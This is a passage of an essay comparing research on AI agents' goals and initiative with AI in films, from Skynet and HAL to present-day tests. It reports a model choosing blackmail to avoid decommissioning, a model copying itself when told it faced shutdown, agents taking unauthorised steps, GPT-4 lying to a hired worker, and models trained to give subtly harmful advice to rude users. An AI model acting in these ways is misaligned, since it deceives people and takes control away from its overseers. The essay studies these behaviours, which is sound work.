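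Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It kept inquiring into its own nature for ten cycles in Szeider's loop, but produced something in only 32.2 per cent of its open-ended runs among the public-service files. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Szeider counted reflection as activity, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked mainly for files and tasks. Their prompts also did not require the agent to choose something to explore.

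Other recent agents vary in how much their makers decided for them. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) began work when its user had been away for 30 minutes and chose its own tasks, but a built-in trigger started it and built-in routines guided its choices. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that was very good at solving the tasks it invented but less good at choosing them. Its designers had made inventing tasks a separate stage of the program. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) offers more support for unprompted initiative. Nobody prompted its agent, Eko, to generate tasks, experiment or play, yet its activity came to resemble play and produced knowledge it could reuse. But Eko had some direction, and one agent can't show how common such behaviour is.

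Agents that do have a task may take more initiative than anyone wants. In 2026, agents at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took unauthorised steps while working on tasks that people had given them. This is initiative of the second grade, because the agents chose only the means. These cases fit the competence claim, since an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle. They also show that an agent does not need a goal of its own to do something its developers would have forbidden.

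An unauthorised step would be evidence of the third grade only if it served something other than the task. Suppose an agent has to order tiles and uses a colleague's password to log in to the supplier's website. If it stops once it has its own password, it was probably just trying to order the tiles. If it keeps collecting passwords after the tiles have arrived, the order no longer explains its behaviour.

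### Why behaviour leaves goals uncertain

This test would be easier to interpret with an animal than with a language model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so someone who knows two of them can often work out the third. A dog that whines at the door probably wants to go out, so its owner can learn what it believes by watching what it does. Observers of a language model are often unsure of its beliefs and its desires, so they have to infer both from its actions alone.

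A single false statement by an AI agent can have several explanations. If an agent tells a homeowner that her kitchen tiles have arrived when they haven't, it may want to avoid a complaint, or it may have misread the supplier's email. It may be giving a cheerful update because it learned in training that people approve of them, without considering what she will believe. Or it may be treating the exchange as a story about a dishonest builder.

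Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing the situation. If the email says in large letters that the tiles are delayed and the agent still makes its claim about them, it is unlikely to have misread the email. If the agent drops the claim when it learns that the owner is standing in the kitchen, it seems to be considering what she believes, since an agent with a mere habit of sending cheerful updates would probably keep making it.

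Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to act it out. Smith and colleagues examined a test of honesty that casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have suggested that idea. Still, many tests of preferences share the weakness of being recognizable as research, since hardly anyone else asks a chatbot to choose between lives in Japan and lives in America.

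A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. But in the secret-agent test, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. So a model that misstates its identity might be lying in one conversation and honestly mistaken in another.

A model's answers about what it wants are not reliable evidence, because its reports about itself depend on the text it is given. After his agents had finished, Szeider sometimes switched the model behind a conversation and asked the new one to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). OpenAI's o3 rated itself 1 when the conversation was its own, but 5.3 on average when it took over conversations from Claude Sonnet 4.

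An agent's actions, such as editing files or spending money, are better evidence than its words, and observers can compare the two. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Smith's team think this record is useful for present models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing down a plan. But the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, and later models may be able to plan without it.

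Internal evidence could help show what a model believes, which its behaviour alone leaves unclear. Before GPT-OSS-20B made a move in the grid, Arghal's team used a small network to read from the model's activations where it took itself, the walls and the goal to be. The network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the recovered map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. However, the recovered maps were blurred, and some of the matches will be coincidences because the model has only four possible moves.

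The researchers could also read part of a plan from the model's activations. After the model had reasoned, another small network predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the network correctly predicted its next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. But these results show only that the activations contain this information. When the researchers altered the activations as if the goal square had moved, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so the researchers have not established which internal states direct the moves.

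The researchers in this experiment also knew where the goal was, an advantage they would lack in a search for unassigned goals. To find a standing goal, they would need to find an internal state that recurs across unrelated tasks and changes behaviour in all of them when altered. Mazeika's team could read a model's preference scores from its activations, but that does not show that altering the scores would change behaviour across tasks.

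Smith's team add that there may be no such state to find, because a language model's goals could be spread through its computations, like the habit of bringing the queen out early in Dennett's example of a chess program. If so, researchers could search the model's activations, find nothing that looked like a goal, and still be wrong to conclude that the model had none.

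## How films portray machine will

In films, the machine or another character usually states what the machine wants, whereas researchers often can't tell whether a real AI agent wants anything. Films are less clear about how the machine came to want it, and several famous stories about rebellious machines don't depend on understanding leading to intention.

### Where film machines get their goals

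One way to sort the stories is to compare what people wanted each machine to do with what it does.

| Machine | What people wanted from it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, *Terminator 2* (1991) | To run America's defences | Becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off |
| Samantha, *Her* (2013) | To organise a man's life and keep him company | Develops interests of her own and leaves him |
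| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To run a spaceship and complete its mission | Kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it |
| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | To prevent war | Rules the world by threatening to launch missiles |
| WOPR, *WarGames* (1983) | To work out how to win a nuclear war | Tries to launch real missiles in order to win a game |
| VIKI, *I, Robot* (2004) | To keep people from harm | Takes away people's freedom to protect them from one another |
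| M3GAN, *M3GAN* (2023) | To protect a girl | Kills people who threaten or upset her |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* (2015) | To escape by winning over a visitor | Does so, and leaves him locked in |

Skynet and Samantha acquire aims that nobody gave them. Skynet learns rapidly, becomes self-aware, and from then on fights to survive. Nobody in the film says that it does this to carry out its assigned task, though one could argue that a defence computer has to stay on to defend anything. Samantha's makers designed her to grow through experience, so they partly shaped what she became, but they didn't ask her to be curious about having a body or to prefer the company of other operating systems. In both stories, will emerges with awareness, so both rely on the disputed inference.

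People supplied the goals of HAL, Colossus, WOPR and VIKI, so those goals don't have to come from awareness. HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important for him to endanger. The sequel, *2010* (1984), adds that officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic task of reporting information accurately. VIKI starts from the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* quotes in full: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. VIKI reasons that people at liberty will keep harming one another, a conclusion that a machine with no awareness could also reach from that law.

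In *WarGames*, a machine with an assigned goal comes to understand nuclear war much better, which changes its choice of move but doesn't give it a new ambition. A teenager thinks he has found an unreleased computer game and starts a nuclear war in it, and the machine, WOPR, keeps playing after he disconnects. It stops only after it has played noughts and crosses against itself, then simulated every war plan it knows, and found that nobody wins.

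*M3GAN* starts as a story about a bad order. An engineer tells a robot doll to protect her niece from physical and emotional harm, and the doll takes the order so far that it kills people. Near the end, however, it announces that it has a new primary user, itself, and the order doesn't explain this change of loyalty. *The Wild Robot* (2024) is a gentler example. Roz, a household robot, washes up on an island without people and goes from animal to animal asking for a task. She has plenty of initiative, but at first it all serves a purpose her makers built in. Later she becomes attached to the gosling she is raising and overrides her programming for his sake.

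It is harder to tell where Ava's intentions come from in *Ex Machina*. Her maker invites a young programmer to judge whether she is conscious, then reveals that the real test was whether she could use the programmer to escape. The test doesn't explain why she wanted to escape. Her maker may have built that wish into her, or it may have come with her intelligence. After escaping, she visits a busy street crossing, as she had told the programmer she would like to, though the test didn't require it.

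The philosopher Stephen Asma, in *AI Films and the Fudging of Consciousness*, sees a striving for life in Ava, and he regards such striving as the source of all agency. He complains that even the best films don't explain where such feelings come from. In *Upgrade* (2018), for example, a chip in a paralysed man's body takes him over to achieve its own goals. Asma thinks the chip couldn't have goals, because wanting is a bodily state and the chip has no body. A functionalist would reject that theory of wanting but could still agree that the film never explains where the chip's goals come from.

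### Why stories give machines motives

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops about AI stories, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2017 and 2018 and attended by more than 150 experts. It observes that film and television need bodies, and that storytelling in general favours human actors in human dramas. The easiest way to put a machine into such a drama is to make it resemble a person. Viewers identify with the robots of the television series *Westworld* because they are watching human actors express human emotions in familiar plots about escape and self-discovery.

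A character in a drama needs to want something. A machine that watches a kitchen and answers questions would give a screenwriter very little plot, so the action would have to come from the people around it. In an old example, rumour credited the medieval scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with making a bronze head that could answer any question. The head understands everything but never acts on its own initiative, and the stories end with a mishap or with somebody, sometimes a terrified layperson, destroying it.

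Workshop participants also heard about an analysis of a dataset of over 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. However, the report covers the English-speaking West. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a Royal Society news item about the report, contrasts hyper-aggressive Western figures like the Terminator with Japanese fiction, which more often presents the machine as a friend or tool. Its example, the robot cat Doraemon, shows that a machine in a drama doesn't have to be hostile, even if it may need motives.

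Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- machines that fulfil one's desires, and people no longer needing each other
- power over others, and machines that rise up against us

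Of the four fears, only an uprising requires a machine that acts against people, and Colossus shows that even an uprising can start with an order. The other three could come true with machines that did exactly what people asked. The survey shows what people imagine, but a fear that is common in fiction can still be justified.

### Film machines and present systems

People sometimes retell a real experiment as a story of a machine awakening. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares two such stories with the transcripts. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, went to a website and hired a human to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, given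 it an account on that website, a false name and a credit card, and, when it lost track, reminded it what to do. GPT-4 made up the excuse itself, so it chose part of the means, but the researchers set the goal.

The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and that such systems want to survive as we do. Quanta Magazine traces this story to a test in which researchers told a model that it must promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email which said that it faced shutdown because the company had dropped that aim, and which explained how it could copy itself. The experiment resembled *2001*, in which a computer acts on goals people gave it, but Hinton's retelling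 was closer to *The Terminator*, in which a machine develops its own will to survive.

The magazine concludes that today's systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals. This is slightly overstated, since training can give a model tendencies that nobody asked for, such as picking up a useless key in a grid. But these tendencies are very different from Samantha's interests, and most of what an AI agent pursues still comes from a prompt.

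Machines in films also act on their own initiative. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* decides to spy on the crew, and Samantha in *Her* sends the man's letters to a publisher without asking him. A language model, by contrast, runs only when a program calls it, though an agent already working on a task may take steps nobody requested.

Film machines usually have a single, lasting self. When an astronaut removes HAL's memory modules in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL goes back to its earliest memories and sings a song it learned then. A language model, by contrast, may serve thousands of people at once without one conversation affecting another, and what carries over between sessions depends largely on notes that other software keeps. *Her* comes closest to this when Samantha admits she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, but she remembers them all and is still a single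 self when she leaves.

In the Terminator films, Skynet wakes up at an exact time. Developers train real models through a very large number of small adjustments, though an ability or tendency may still appear quickly. They can save copies along the way and test each one, but these tests measure what the model does, and no known test would detect the moment it woke up.

### HAL's fear of death

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL tells the astronaut who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress, 2026), Maarten Boudry argues that this fear is a human trait projected onto a machine. A chess program doesn't resist when someone switches it off just before it delivers checkmate. People may assume that any agent would cling to life because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents they knew were products of natural selection.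 Boudry also thinks we can imagine an intelligence that understands without striving for anything.

He recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that always yield to further instructions. One might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. By itself, this rule would not always prevent resistance. Suppose Russell's coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first. The rule works while the robot expects to deliver the coffee, because by resisting it would lose a likely reward of 1. Once it is sure that someone is about to switch it off, the rule no longer deters it, because it would get 0 for giving in anyway. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody notices its resistance and it delivers the coffee, resisting has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0 for giving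 in. Rewarding it with 1 for giving in would solve this, but the robot would then gain as much from being switched off as from fetching coffee. Making its goal yield to instructions is the better proposal, provided that training produces such a goal.

A machine could also resist shutdown without fear, because being shut down would keep it from achieving its goal. Hinton gave this argument, known as instrumental convergence, when Quanta Magazine asked him about survival instincts. HAL partly fits it, since HAL cites the mission before saying it is afraid.

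Language models have produced reasoning of this kind. In a well-known test, a model manages email at a fictional company and learns that an executive called Kyle plans to decommission it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that chose blackmail. Without mentioning any wish to go on living, the model reasoned that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that it had to prevent its decommissioning, which would end its ability to serve them.

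Boudry finds the blackmail test unconvincing. Every detail of the prompt pointed towards blackmail, and in the emails sympathetic colleagues mourned the system's shutdown as if a friend were being executed. He argues that a model that is good at continuing stories will continue this one without caring what happens to it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to Hinton's reasoning more generally. She told Quanta Magazine that a person fetching a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop her.

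Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose enactive theory ties understanding to staying alive, thinks that self-preservation can't be a subgoal. A machine that really cared about existing would put that before its users' tasks. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works but loses its skills if it stays idle. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. This is a plausible account of what caring would involve, but it doesn't fully answer Hinton, because a machine could block its own shutdown for the sake of a task without caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense.

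Boudry and Mitchell accept, as Shanahan and colleagues do, that role-play can do real damage, for instance if a model has access to someone's bank account. Boudry's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect fear of death to come with intelligence, but it gives us little reason to expect that machines will always let us switch them off.

### Whether stories shape the machines

If a model acts out the stories it has learned, films and novels about rebellious machines might help to produce such machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion word fragments. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most documents about AI removed,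 along with those about sinister non-human intelligences such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The artificial documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI in 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers want or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, while the other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after the researchers had trained all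 the models as chatbots and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Matching documents | No matching documents | Matching documents, after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The effect carried over to questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. Text about badly behaved AI had much less effect. The increase from 45 to 51 per cent disappeared on questions without matching documents, and both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. After chatbot training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice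 and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

Timing made a big difference. When the researchers added the text about badly behaved AI only at the end, as half of the final billion word-fragments, the model made the bad choice 74 per cent of the time. After chatbot training it still did so 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model given ordinary text. So descriptions of AI can make a model's choices worse, at least if they come late.

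Tice and colleagues also tested models about every 8.4 billion word fragments during the last tenth of their training. The share of bad choices typically reached its final level early in this stage. That is fast compared with the whole of training, but a shift in a model's answers is much less than the awakening Skynet undergoes in the films.

These results bear on the claim that understanding produces goals, because what the models had read about AI affected their choices far more than how much they understood. After chatbot training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI averaged 45 per cent on seven tests of general ability, and the model trained on ordinary text averaged 49. Despite these similar scores, one model made the bad choice almost four times as often as the other.

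The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers point out. The models were small, and the researchers trained only one of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The questions were multiple choice, so the answers show how a model expects an AI to act more than what the model itself would do with real tools. The researchers also didn't use the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies use. The experiment gives little evidence about films in particular, because the text about AI that was removed included safety research and news as well as science fiction. Long stories about kind AI characters, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with an AI companion, worked much less well than the short documents about specific situations.

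Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues at the company think its models most likely learned from science fiction how AIs are expected to behave, and behave that way when their safety training doesn't cover a situation. As evidence, they report that a model misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, the name used in its safety training. They then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

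This shows that good examples help, but not that science fiction caused the original behaviour, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Anthropic was also testing its own models, mostly on a few invented scenarios, and it isn't sure which features of the stories matter. Its stories may have worked better than those in the other experiment because they often narrated a character's reasons and emotions, but its models were also more capable.

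A language model can also pick up behaviour from stories about human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with a user who became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

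In another experiment, a different model learned from stories about an adviser whose body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, though the adviser never said so and still gave good advice. Afterwards the model was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. A model can therefore pick up a preference that nobody stated or asked it to have, but the preference still comes from a character.

In *Story Imprinting*, the characters most like a model influenced it most. When helpful advisers in the stories often talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the helpful assistant picked up the bee habit more often. The paper used small sets of stories late in training, so a large body of fiction could have a different effect. But if the pattern holds, removing every robot film from the training data wouldn't be enough to keep an assistant from learning resentment, because it could also learn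 it from a polite human character who has put up with too many insults.
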